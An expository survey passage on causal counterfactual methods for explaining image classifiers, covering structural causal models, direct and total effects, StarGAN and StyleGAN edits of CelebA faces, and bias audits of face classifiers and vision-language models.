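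### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

A structural causal model (SCM) has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its causes and some independent noise. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) uses the example of a slippery floor. The season affects both the chance of rain and whether the neighbours run their sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler makes the floor wet, and a wet floor is slippery. The noise covers everything the graph leaves out, such as a neighbour forgetting to set the timer.

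To intervene on the sprinkler, one replaces its equation with "off" and keeps all the others. This shows how often the floor would be slippery if the sprinkler never ran. A counterfactual question concerns one particular day. Suppose that on a dry summer day the sprinkler was on and the floor was slippery. Would it have been slippery with the sprinkler off? Answering takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. It did not rain, so the noise on that day must have been of a kind that produces no rain.
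2. Change the concept. The sprinkler is now off, whatever the season.
3. Regenerate everything downstream with the same noise. Without rain or a sprinkler the floor stays dry, so nobody slips.

Textbooks call these steps abduction, action and prediction. Abduction matters because an individual's past is often evidence of how that individual would respond to a change. For example, in Bjøru and colleagues' model of celebrities' faces, the noise assigns each person one of sixteen possible rules linking gender and age to grey hair, and only five of these rules have a probability above zero.

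| Rule for grey hair | Probability |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.774 |
| If male and old | 0.151 |
| If old | 0.071 |
| If male or old | 0.003 |
| Always | 0.001 |

An old man with grey hair cannot follow the first rule, and the other four have a total probability of 0.226. If he were young, only the last two would still make him grey, so the probability that he would have grey hair is 0.004/0.226, or about 0.018. The probability for a young man about whom we know nothing else is lower, at 0.004, because the old man's grey hair is some evidence that he is one of the few men who are grey at any age.

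### Direct and total effects

Goyal and colleagues write their intervention as a sequence of three assignments:

$$(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k) = h(\varepsilon_C), \qquad C_0 = a, \qquad I = g(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k, \varepsilon_I)$$

The function h produces all the concepts of an image at once from the noise ε_C. The second assignment then overwrites one of them with the value a, and the third is the generative process g from before, with its noise now written ε_I. Because h runs before the overwrite, the other concepts don't change. If C₀ is age, a young person who is made old keeps the same hair and eyesight. The result is a direct effect, which is the effect of a concept with all others held fixed. For a total effect, the concepts that C₀ causes would also change before the image is generated.

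Suppose that being old adds 0.2 to a classifier's score and grey hair adds 0.5. Old people have grey hair with probability 0.60 and young people with probability 0.05. The direct effect of age is 0.2. For the total effect, one adds the contribution of the extra grey hair:

$$0.2 + 0.5 \times (0.60 - 0.05) = 0.2 + 0.275 = 0.475$$

An engineer can use the direct effect to check whether the classifier responds to signs of age other than grey hair, such as wrinkles. Someone concerned about the treatment of old people can use the total effect, which measures how much age raises or lowers their scores. If the engineer retrained the classifier to ignore wrinkles, the direct effect would fall to zero, but age would still raise scores by 0.275 through hair colour.

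A direct effect also depends on the values at which the other concepts are fixed. If grey hair added 0.5 only to old faces, age would have a direct effect of 0.2 for people without grey hair and 0.7 for people with it. Goyal and colleagues' definition averages over the mixture of hair colours that h produces.

Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because it does not depend on which concepts the experimenter lists. The total effect of age is 0.475 whichever concepts are listed, but the direct effect, which holds the other listed concepts fixed, changes. If age is the only concept in the model, grey hair counts as part of looking old, and the direct effect is also 0.475. Adding grey hair to the list reduces the direct effect to 0.2. Listing every visible sign of age reduces it to zero, because age then has no other way to change the picture.

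This is a good reason to say what was held fixed when reporting a direct effect. The direct effect is still useful because the engineer's question is about particular features. Computing it also doesn't require knowing which concepts cause which. For a concept that causes none of the others, such as grey hair, the two effects are equal.

### Making a celebrity old

The framework that Bjøru and colleagues published in December 2025 combines a structural causal model (SCM) of the concepts, a generator that turns concept values into an image, and the classifier under study. They test it on CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "young", "smiling" and "attractive". One ResNet-50 classifies faces as young or old, and another classifies them as attractive or unattractive. Both are more than 80% accurate.

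For the age classifier, the researchers selected the concepts that correlate most with the label "young". In their causal graph, age causes grey hair and glasses, while gender causes grey hair and makeup. They drew the arrows using a program that searches the data for statistical dependencies and uses a large language model to decide each arrow's direction. They also required age and gender to be independent, although the two are correlated in CelebA.

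The generator is StarGAN, a GAN that alters a photograph to match a list of concept values. During training, classifiers check whether the altered face has the requested concepts. To keep the rest of the face intact, StarGAN is also trained to recover the original photograph from the altered image and the original concept values.

Instead of an average change in score, Bjøru and colleagues calculate a probability of sufficiency, the probability that changing a concept would be enough to change the classifier's decision. For a photograph x with concept values **z**, where D stands for the concepts that C causes, it is

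$$\sum_{d} P\big(D_{do(C=c')} = d \mid \mathbf{z}\big)\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(G(x, c', d)) = y'\big]$$

The sum runs over every combination d of values that those concepts could take after the change. G(x, c′, d) is the generated face, y′ is the other decision, and the bracket is 1 if the classifier reaches that decision and 0 if it doesn't. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, this is the size of the ICaCE whenever the change can move the decision in only one direction. If the classifier outputs a score with a threshold at 0.5, the bracket doesn't record how far the score moves, so it is 0 for a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 but 1 for a fall from 0.51 to 0.49.

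One example is a woman whom the classifier correctly labels young. She has neither grey hair nor glasses, and ageing could add either, both or neither, which gives four versions of her older face. The classifier still labels her young in the version with neither, but old in the other three. The probability of sufficiency is therefore the probability that ageing would give her grey hair, glasses or both, which is 0.121. (Under the rules in the table, her probability of grey hair is about 0.074, which leaves roughly 0.05 for glasses.) If her hair and glasses stay as they were, the probability of sufficiency is zero, so age affects the decision for this photograph only through the other two concepts.

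The next table compares three ways of modelling the concepts. The first uses one fully specified set of equations, including the noise probabilities. The second uses every set of equations compatible with the graph and the data, and gives the lowest and highest answers. The third treats the concepts as independent, which gives the direct effect.

| Model of the concepts | One woman made old, young → old | All young people labelled young, young → old | Makeup added to young women, unattractive → attractive |
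|---|---|---|---|
| One full set of equations | 0.121 | 0.972 | 0.410 |
| All compatible equations | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.401 to 0.442 |
| Independent concepts | 0.000 | 0.966 | 0.353 |

The graph makes almost no difference in the middle column, because StarGAN's other signs of age are enough to change the decision for 96.6% of faces, so grey hair and glasses can add very little. The graph matters more for makeup. In the model for attractiveness, makeup also affects whether a woman appears to have a pointy nose or arched eyebrows. Treating the concepts as independent gives 0.353, which is below the lowest value any compatible set of equations allows.

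Among the concepts that don't cause other concepts, grey hair matters most to the age classifier. Adding it changes the decision from young to old for 31.8% of people (58.0% of men and 18.1% of women). Adding glasses does so for 0.2%. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the faces with grey hair look worse than the others, probably because CelebA contains few grey-haired people, so poor image quality may explain some of the changed decisions.

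Bjøru and colleagues also compare their results with TCAV. For young women whom the second classifier labels unattractive, arching the eyebrows changes the decision in 3.4% of cases. The TCAV score for arched eyebrows in women is 0.995, close to the maximum. TCAV measures only whether the classifier's score would rise, so the TCAV score can be high even if few faces cross the decision threshold. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts may also have inflated it. They don't know the exact effect, so they can't tell which method is more accurate.

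### Five assumptions and how they fail

An experimenter has to be able to set the concept without changing any others. Earlier examples showed how mutually exclusive concepts prevent this, and the same problem arises with grey hair and baldness. To give a bald man grey hair, a generator must also make him no longer bald, so the estimated effect of grey hair will include the effect of that change.

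The causal graph must be correct, and there must be no hidden common cause that matters. Bjøru and colleagues include an arrow from gender to smiling. They argue that social expectations may affect how often people smile, but admit that the correlation could instead come from how the photographs were selected. In that case, changing someone's gender in the model would wrongly change their smile. Estimating direct effects doesn't require these arrows, but a hidden cause can still affect those estimates through the generator, which learns from the same photographs.

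The generator must change only the requested concept. If StarGAN learned only the label "young", it might turn hair grey whenever it made a face old. In the worked example, a generator that gave every old face grey hair would give an estimated effect of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.675, which is neither the direct effect nor the total effect. Bjøru and colleagues expect that training StarGAN on age and grey hair together will let it change each separately, but they check this only by looking at the images.

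They also describe a subtler off-target change, which arises because "young" has only two values and StarGAN tends to give every young person the same typical young age. Suppose an experimenter uses StarGAN to change only the makeup of a woman in her forties who is labelled "young". The new image may also make her look thirty. If the classifier then changes its decision, the experimenter would attribute the whole change to makeup, even though her younger appearance may have contributed. Comparing two generated images, as Dec-CaCE does for the coloured bars, would remove much of this error, because both would show the same typical age.

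The training data must contain the required combinations of concepts. Parafita and Vitrià give the example of a woman with a moustache, which celebrity photographs rarely show. A GAN learns to produce images that resemble its training data, so it may fail to add the moustache, or make the face more masculine to accommodate it. The estimates can also rest on very few people. Of the 2,000 test photographs that Bjøru and colleagues use, only 15 show women who wear glasses, do not already have grey hair, and are classified as young.

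Finally, the labels must match the concept the user wants to measure. CelebA's "young" and "big nose" labels record someone's judgement of a photograph. If annotators judged age partly by hair colour, the label "old" partly reflects grey hair, and no generator trained on it can fully separate the two. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* adds that noisy labels may undermine the assumptions behind a causal graph.

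### Why data alone do not determine the counterfactual

Even with perfect labels and unlimited photographs, counterfactuals are usually not identifiable, meaning that the data and stated assumptions allow more than one value for each.

Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: association (how often old people have grey hair), intervention (how often people would have grey hair if we made them old) and counterfactuals (whether this particular person would have had grey hair had they been old). In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022), Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that, for almost every SCM, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at higher levels unanswered.

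Moving from the first level to the second requires distinguishing correlation from causation. If old people in photographs tend to have grey hair, age may cause grey hair, or some third factor may cause both. If a third factor were responsible, making people old would not change their hair colour, and the total effect in the worked example would be 0.2 instead of 0.475. The causal direction is clear for age and grey hair, but it is an open question for gender and smiling.

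The step from the second level to the third is less familiar. Here are three models in which 5% of people would have grey hair if young and 60% would if old.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey at any age | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Grey only if old | 55% | 57% | 60% |
| Grey only if young | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Never grey | 40% | 38% | 35% |
| Average total effect of age | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
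| Effect on a young person with grey hair | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

No collection of unrelated photographs can distinguish these models, and neither can an experiment that assigns each person an age at random. The models have the same CaCE but give different effects for a young person who already has grey hair. In model A, this person's hair is grey at any age, so making them old raises the classifier's score by 0.2. In model C, their hair would not be grey if they were old, so the score falls by 0.3.

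Model A is more plausible, since we know from everyday experience that hair that has turned grey rarely turns back. Bjøru and colleagues use the same kind of knowledge to rule out equations in which someone would have grey hair if young but not if old. One could even check the equations for age by following people for several decades, but for a concept such as gender there is usually nothing comparable to observe, so the experimenter has to choose the equations.

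Images add another source of ambiguity because many faces fit the same list of concepts. In *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024), Pan and Bareinboim proved that images and their labels are not enough to determine how an image would look if one of its features were different. Knowing the causal graph as well is still not enough in general. They therefore require only that the generator handle the features the user cares about consistently with the graph and the data. Many generators can meet this requirement, and none of them has to produce the true counterfactual image.

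The data determine the average total effect, as in the table, if the graph is right, nothing important is hidden, and all the necessary combinations occur. For individuals, one can calculate bounds on the effect, as Bjøru and colleagues do by considering all compatible equations. In the example, the effect of age must lie between 0.489 and 0.516 for a young person without grey hair, and between −0.3 and 0.2 for a young person with grey hair.

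The second range is wide because young people with grey hair are rare. Bjøru and colleagues warn that after an unlikely observation, a counterfactual probability can range from 0 to 1, so two models that fit the data equally well may give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty. Their own narrow intervals cover only the uncertainty about the equations. If an arrow in the causal graph is wrong or the generator is poor, the true value could lie outside those intervals.

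### Generators that follow a causal graph

Dec-CaCE and EncDec-CaCE change one concept value and let the generator determine everything else. Other researchers have combined generators with an explicit causal graph, so that the program first computes which concepts should change and then generates the image.

Parafita and Vitrià do this with a small neural network for each concept, which calculates the probabilities of the concept's values from the values of its causes. After an intervention, they draw new values for every concept downstream and leave the others unchanged. They deliberately skip the step of inferring the noise. A computer can use a random number between 0 and 1 to pick one of three hair colours, but it is arbitrary whether the low numbers stand for blond or for grey. If the same number were kept after the probabilities changed, the new hair colour could therefore depend on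 how the program assigned numbers to colours. Drawing a new value avoids this arbitrary choice, but ignores what can be inferred about the person from their present hair. This method corresponds to model B in the table above.

In 2019 they could not find a suitable generator. CausalGAN follows a causal graph but lacks the encoder needed to edit a given photograph. Two other generators could edit photographs, but the images deteriorated when several attributes changed at once, and measuring a total effect requires such changes.

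They therefore tested their method on 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes covering every combination of six properties, such as object shape and floor colour, so they could look up each counterfactual image instead of generating it. They invented a causal graph, sampled images according to it, and trained a classifier to recognise a hidden "type" that influenced some of the properties. For one misclassified image, they tried every value of every property, with 100 counterfactuals for each. Only changing the floor colour corrected the mistake. In their graph, floor colour also affects the picture's brightness, so this is a total effect, but changing the brightness alone did not correct the decision. They did not repeat the analysis without the graph, so the test shows that the method works but not how much the graph contributed.

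ImageCFGen, which Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma published in 2022, combines a GAN with an SCM of the image's attributes and supplied an encoder for existing photographs. Bjøru and colleagues note that methods of this kind estimate the equations from observed data, under assumptions such as linear relationships and additive noise. Those assumptions make it easy to infer the noise, which is the first step in computing a counterfactual. Suppose a handwritten digit's brightness equals 100 plus 20 times its thickness plus noise. A digit with thickness 3 and brightness 170 must have noise of 10, so at thickness 4 its brightness would be 190. But this single answer depends on the assumed form of the equation. If the noise multiplied the thickness instead, the counterfactual brightness would be different.

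*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) carries out all three steps with a diffusion model. To infer the noise, it runs the denoising process in reverse, which turns the photograph into a noise image that preserves its layout. An encoder also summarises the person's general appearance in a short list of numbers. The model then regenerates the photograph from both, using the new concept values. On small CelebA images, going from no guidance to a guidance scale of 3 in the version without the encoder raised a separate classifier's F1 score for the requested glasses from 94 to 99 out of 100, but it also increased the error in reproducing an unchanged photograph almost sixfold.

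In the causal graph for the face experiment, smiling causes an open mouth. The experimenters therefore open the mouth whenever they add a smile and close it whenever they remove one. Many people smile with their mouths closed, so a total effect calculated this way would give the mouth too much weight. In early trials, changing the smile sometimes also removed people's hair or glasses. To prevent this, the experimenters gave the generator four more labels as inputs (male, lipstick, bald and hat). The arrow from smile to mouth could not have prevented these changes, because they came from correlations with attributes that the graph left out.

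The same paper removes small triangular and circular skin markers from mammograms, because classifiers can mistake them for a sign of breast cancer. The markers cause none of the other listed concepts, so the causal graph has no arrows between concepts, and the direct and total effects are equal. The generator removed about 95% of the triangles and 92% of the circles.

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) gives the most direct test of when a causal graph helps. It compares three ways of choosing the concept values for a generator. The first changes one value and holds the others fixed. The second, called undirected, also updates every concept correlated with the changed one, regardless of cause and effect. The third updates only the concepts downstream of the changed one in a causal graph.

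The first two rows of the table below come from handwritten digits whose colours depend on the digit. They give the log-likelihood of the colour under the known process, so higher is better. The other two rows come from chest X-rays, using a graph in which age causes fluid around the lungs and both reduce lung volume. They measure unwanted changes, so lower is better.

| Change | What is measured | Others fixed | Undirected | Causal graph |
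|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Fit of the foreground colour | −2.56 | −1.52 | −1.51 |
| Background colour | Fit of the foreground colour | −1.04 | −2.72 | −1.04 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Error in apparent age, in years | 3.5 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Lung size | Share of images where fluid wrongly appears or disappears | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Holding everything else fixed gives the wrong colours when the experimenters change a cause, such as the digit. When they change an effect, holding everything else fixed works as well as using the graph, but following correlations makes unwanted changes. For example, removing fluid from the lungs also makes the patient look younger. The last row shows that, even with the graph, the generator gets the fluid wrong in about three out of ten images where the instructions leave it unchanged.

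These advantages depend on having the right graph. When the experimenters reversed the arrows in one of the digit models, the causal version did as badly as the worse of the other two methods on every measure. The paper therefore suggests that one of those two may be preferable when the graph is uncertain.

The experimenters also added generated X-rays to biased training data and measured how well a new classifier detected fluid. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, these X-rays raised the average score from 78.9 to 79.8 when the other concepts were held fixed, to 81.5 with the undirected method and to 81.7 with the causal graph. Adding the direction of causation therefore improved the score much less than knowing which concepts are related. This may not be true when measuring a classifier's dependence on a concept, because the undirected method would attribute some of the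 effect of looking younger to the lungs. If the graph is in doubt, holding the other concepts fixed is safer, because the result is still a direct effect as long as the generator does keep them fixed.

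## Audits of face classifiers, where no exact effect is known

CelebA has no pairs of photographs of the same person that differ only in hair colour. An auditor therefore can't calculate the exact effect of hair colour on a classifier, and can't easily check whether a generator that turns someone's hair blonde has kept everything else fixed. Researchers have tried several substitutes for the exact effect.

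### Blonde hair and a gender classifier

In the 2020 revision of their paper, Goyal and colleagues trained ResNet-100 networks to classify CelebA photographs as women or men, with blonde hair as the concept. They controlled the bias by leaving out some training photographs. In the most biased set, 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde.

Goyal and colleagues used StarGAN, a face-editing GAN that Bjøru and colleagues later used to make celebrities look older, to compute a reference value. StarGAN changes the hair colour in each test photograph, and the reference value is the average difference between the classifier's scores for the original and edited photographs. Goyal and colleagues did this only for hair colour, because earlier work had shown that StarGAN could edit it realistically. The table shows effects on the score for "woman".

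| Blonde women / blonde men | StarGAN reference | EncDec-CaCE | Dec-CaCE | TCAV | ConExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.755 | 0.152 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.513 | 0.585 | 1.000 | 0.752 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.440 | 0.537 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.474 | 0.479 | 0.978 | 0.642 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.209 | 0.953 | 0.376 |

EncDec-CaCE is never more than 0.01 from the reference, and Dec-CaCE never more than 0.09. ConExp is between 0.10 and 0.26 too high.

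But the reference comes from another generator, so the agreement could reflect shared errors. For example, blonde women in celebrity photographs may wear more makeup than other women, and two generators trained on such photographs may both add makeup when they lighten the hair. The reference also, like EncDec-CaCE, subtracts the score of a generated image from the score of a real one, so both include any change in score that occurs just because one image is generated. This may be why EncDec-CaCE comes closer to the reference than Dec-CaCE, which compares two generated images.

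Another result in the same revision is a reason not to trust the match. In the scenes with a pasted object, where the exact effect is known, it is 0.694 in the 99% and 1% setting. Dec-CaCE gives 0.651, but EncDec-CaCE gives only 0.345. EncDec-CaCE therefore underestimates the effect by about half on a simpler problem, although it agrees almost perfectly with StarGAN on faces. On faces, three estimates from two generators all rise from about 0.05 in the mildly biased set to about 0.5 in the heavily biased ones, but the exact size of the effect is much less certain.

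For eyeglasses there are only two examples, with no reference at all to check them against. In the first, the classifier was trained on a set where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. Its score for "woman" on a woman with glasses falls from 0.88 to 0.40 when the VAE removes the glasses, an individual effect of 0.48. In the second, the classifier was trained on a set where 60% of the women and 40% of the men wore glasses, and the score for another face falls from 0.94 to 0.92. That image also passed through the VAE, so blur alone does not always change the score much, although it may do so for the first classifier.

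### Directions in a GAN's latent space

The VAE of Goyal and colleagues takes the concept value as an input. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, showed how to edit faces with a GAN that has no such input. (A later version of the paper is called *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*.) They trained their GAN, G, on CelebA to turn a list of 128 random numbers, z, into a face. They then had to find how to change z to make the face younger, for example, or give it a beard.

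They first trained an encoder to estimate the z that would generate a given image. For each attribute, they encoded 800 photographs with the label and 800 without it. The two groups had equal shares of smiling faces and equal shares of men, so that the difference between them would not reflect smiling or gender. They then used a linear classifier to find the direction between the groups, as TCAV does with activations. The attribute vector d is this direction scaled to length 1. Unlike a TCAV direction, d is in the generator's input space, so adding it to z produces a new face that a person can look at.

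The classifier under study detects smiles, with an accuracy of 89%. Its sensitivity to an attribute is

$$S_f(d) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

which, like Dec-CaCE, compares two generated images. Denton and colleagues also counted how often the edit changes the decision. In the table, each percentage is a share of the faces that had the first label before the edit.

| Edit | Smiling → not smiling | Not smiling → smiling |
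|---|---|---|
| Younger | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Stubble added | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Goatee added | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Beard removed | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Heavy makeup added | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Lipstick added | 1.7% | 16.3% |

For lipstick, the errors on real photographs are in the same direction. Among people who are not smiling, the classifier wrongly detects a smile in 17.5% of those wearing lipstick and 12.1% of those without it.

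The percentages do not rank the attributes by importance. Each comes from a step of length 1 in the latent space, which might add a full goatee but make a face look only a few years younger. Denton and colleagues found that the score changes roughly in proportion to the length of the step, so the ranking would depend on the step length chosen for each attribute.

They looked at the images to check that the mouth stayed the same. It did when they changed age, stubble or makeup, but the direction for high cheekbones also changed the mouth, so they drew no conclusion about bias from that direction. Adding makeup sometimes removed a beard or altered the hair, because these features are correlated in CelebA. Since removing a beard by itself changes the classification of 11.8% of unsmiling faces to smiling, part of the 12.4% for makeup may be due to beard removal.

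Denton and colleagues declined to edit the label "Male". They object that the label treats gender as binary and plainly visible in a face, which harms people who do not fit the two categories. Editing it would also change a set of features that Hollywood associates with men. They recommend editing attributes defined by mostly objective facial characteristics. They also caution that the latent space contains no model of causation. If editing makeup also changes hair, the GAN has learned a correlation between them, and the resulting score change is neither a direct nor a total effect of makeup.

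*Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) tests directions for smiling learned from CelebA photographs in which smiling is correlated with being female and young. The directions also changed gender and age, more visibly when the linear classifier had stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps its weights small.

### People rate what changed

If a generator cannot change one attribute at a time, an auditor can still measure what it did change. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) paid people to do this for thousands of generated faces. They started from a well-known result. In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru had tested commercial gender classifiers on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, and found by far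 the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 classifiers, one on CelebA and one on the more balanced FairFace dataset, and both showed the same pattern on these portraits.

The portraits alone cannot show that skin colour causes the errors. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the benchmark have short hair, so a classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men will make more mistakes on dark-skinned women.

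To separate the two, Balakrishnan and colleagues made what they call transects, sets of matched faces that differ in chosen attributes. The generator was StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic portraits. They had people rate 5,000 random faces, fitted a linear model that predicts each attribute from the latent vector, and used the models to find a direction for each attribute. These directions overlap: shortening the hair also made faces more masculine. For two attributes with directions n of length 1, the correction is

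$$v_{\text{hair}} = n_{\text{hair}} - (n_{\text{hair}} \cdot n_{\text{gender}})\, n_{\text{gender}}$$

The correction subtracts the part of the hair direction that points along the gender direction. A step along the corrected direction leaves the linear model's estimate of gender unchanged, and the faces in the images no longer became more masculine. The correction works only for attributes on the list, and only to the extent that a linear model describes them.

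Each of the 1,000 transects has eight faces, one for every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each attribute of each face, and their ratings were used as the true labels instead of the instructions given to the generator. For example, one face was meant to be female, but the raters saw a man, so it counted as male. Removing unrealistic and ambiguous images left 5,713 of the 8,000 faces, and then removing children and teenagers left 5,335.

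Balakrishnan and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the classifiers' mistakes:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here p is the probability that the classifier gets the gender of a face wrong, the x_j are the rated attributes, and β_j measures how much attribute j raises or lowers the odds of a mistake when the other rated attributes are held fixed. If lengthening a man's hair sometimes also gives him a beard, the ratings include the beard, so the regression can control for it.

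In this analysis, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, while skin colour had a negligible one. Errors were more common for women with short hair than for women with long hair, whatever their skin colour. An engineer relying on the parliamentary portraits might add more dark-skinned women to the training data, but the transect results support adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as more children and perhaps old people.

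The finding about hair length is better supported than the one about skin colour. When StyleGAN2 turned dark-skinned men into dark-skinned women, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated, so the regression could not adjust for them. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign of a woman, they will make fewer mistakes on these generated women than on real ones, which would hide the bias the portraits seemed to show. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the problem after the ratings were complete. They give it as an example of a hidden confounder but do not measure how often it occurs.

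The transects also do not refute the error rates on the portraits. A dark-skinned woman with short hair is still more likely to be called a man, and she has little reason to care whether her skin tone or her hair length is responsible. The dispute is about what causes the errors and how to fix them. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran two research classifiers on their generated faces, but not the commercial systems.

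*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the approach to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. It uses 48,000 pairs of generated faces and 555,000 human ratings.

### Necessity and sufficiency

An average effect on a score, or on the odds of an error, does not say whose decision an attribute could change. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, ask separately about people with a favourable decision and people with an unfavourable one. For an attribute A (1 if present, 0 if absent) and a decision Y (1 if favourable), they define

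$$\mathrm{NEC} = P(Y_{A \leftarrow 0} = 0 \mid A = 1,\ Y = 1)$$

$$\mathrm{SUF} = P(Y_{A \leftarrow 1} = 1 \mid A = 0,\ Y = 0)$$

where the subscript A ← 0 means the decision after removing the attribute. The necessity score, NEC, applies to people who have the attribute and a favourable decision, and gives the share who would lose that decision without the attribute. The sufficiency score, SUF, applies to people who have neither, and gives the share who would get a favourable decision if they had the attribute. It is the same idea as the probability of sufficiency that Bjøru and colleagues calculate.

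Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 young faces attractive. A generator makes those 60 old, and 45 lose the label, so the necessity of youth is 45/60 = 0.75. The classifier also labels 80 of 100 old faces unattractive. When the generator makes those 80 young, 20 gain the attractive label, so the sufficiency of youth is 20/80 = 0.25. In this example, youth is usually necessary for the label but seldom sufficient. If no face changes in the opposite direction, the CaCE of youth on the decision is (45 + 20)/200 = 0.325, which does not show the difference between the two groups.

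Alipour and colleagues applied the scores to a classifier for the CelebA label "attractive". They again used StyleGAN2 as the generator, but replaced the fixed direction for each attribute with a small trained network, the shift predictor, which calculates a new latent vector for each face. The network is trained to make an attribute classifier output the requested values, with a penalty for moving far from the original vector. On 200 generated faces, adding makeup or blonde hair or making the face younger was most often sufficient to change the classifier's output from "unattractive" to "attractive". Adding a moustache or making the face bald or more male most often did the reverse.

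They checked the scores on a logistic regression that predicts attractiveness from the attribute classifier's outputs. Attributes with large positive weights, such as youth and heavy makeup, had high sufficiency scores, and those with large negative weights had high necessity scores when increased. The test is useful because the regression's weights are known exactly. But the attribute classifier both guided the edits and supplied the regression's inputs, so the test could miss errors that affected both.

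The scores assume that the attributes are independent, although "young" and "bald" are not, and Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their edits do not fully separate one attribute from another. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) partly supports the result for baldness. It tests another attractiveness classifier with a different generator and also finds that baldness is the strongest influence against the "attractive" label. It finds that pale skin is the strongest influence in favour, a bias that its baseline of simple image transformations does not reveal.

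### Editing real photographs by instruction

Newer image generators accept a photograph and a written instruction, so an auditor no longer needs to train a generator or search for directions in a latent space. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used one of them, Google's Nano Banana Pro, for a carefully controlled audit of vision-language models, which answer written questions about images.

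They collected 48 photographs of people at work, eight for each of six occupations from cook to chief executive. The editor turned each photograph into ten versions, one for each combination of five racial categories and two genders. It was instructed to keep the background, clothes, pose, expression and approximate age the same. Of the resulting 480 images, 97.9% showed the intended race and gender. Every comparison is between two edited images, so any artifacts common to all the edits should largely cancel out.

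In one task, the model compared two versions of the same photograph and had to say which person appeared to earn more, which appeared better educated, or which it would feel more comfortable approaching. Each of the 48 photographs had ten versions, which made 45 pairs per photograph and 2,160 pairs for each question. Each model was given every pair in both orders, and an answer counted only if it chose the same image both times. That removed 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. Across all valid answers, the models chose the first image 51.1% of the time, so order hardly mattered.

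Chen and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models favoured the male versions on income and the female versions on approachability. A single bias score for each model would have missed that the direction of the gender effect depends on the question. Black women lost nearly all their income comparisons in some models, while white men often won theirs. Results varied most between models on education.

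Chen and colleagues calculate a group's win rate from all pairs that include at least one member of the group, and count a win whenever the model picks a member. A pair of two men therefore always counts as a win for men. Each photograph yields 10 pairs of two men and 25 pairs of a man and a woman, so a model with no preference would give men a win rate of (10 + 12.5)/35, or 64%, rather than 50%. For their charts of the gender effect, they avoid this by using only pairs of one man and one woman of the same race.

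A forced choice also hides the size of an effect. If a model's estimates of two people's wealth differ only very slightly, but it always picks the same person as richer, it produces the same 100% as a model whose estimates differ enormously. Discarding inconsistent answers makes this worse, since some of them are probably close calls. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked for a salary in dollars based on a portrait and a short biography, a measure much closer to a CaCE.

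It is less clear what the editor changed when it changed someone's race. Denton and colleagues avoid the question by editing only visible characteristics, and they mention legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann's argument that it is a mistake to treat race as something one could change while leaving the rest of a person the same. Chen and colleagues measure the model's response to a face that, as drawn by this particular editor, looks, for instance, Black to whoever checks the image. This narrower quantity is reasonable for auditing a model that receives only the photograph, but it does not measure how being Black affects a person's treatment.

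### What the available checks can miss

Repeating an audit with a second generator can show whether a result is peculiar to the first. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their audit with another editor and found similar patterns in the answers to multiple-choice questions. The patterns are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of Nano Banana Pro, but two generators can still share an error if they learned the same correlations, as with StarGAN and the VAE.

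Attribute classifiers can check every image for both the requested change and unintended changes to other attributes. However, they tend to learn the correlations in their training data. A classifier that recognises makeup partly by long hair may report makeup in an image where only the hair has grown. Balakrishnan and colleagues mostly avoided them for this reason. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) instead uses vision-language models to rate sets of edited CelebA faces from 1 to 10, on questions such as whether the faces have become convincingly young or old. A rating for a whole set does not identify the failed edits, and the audit by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that such models judge all faces alike.

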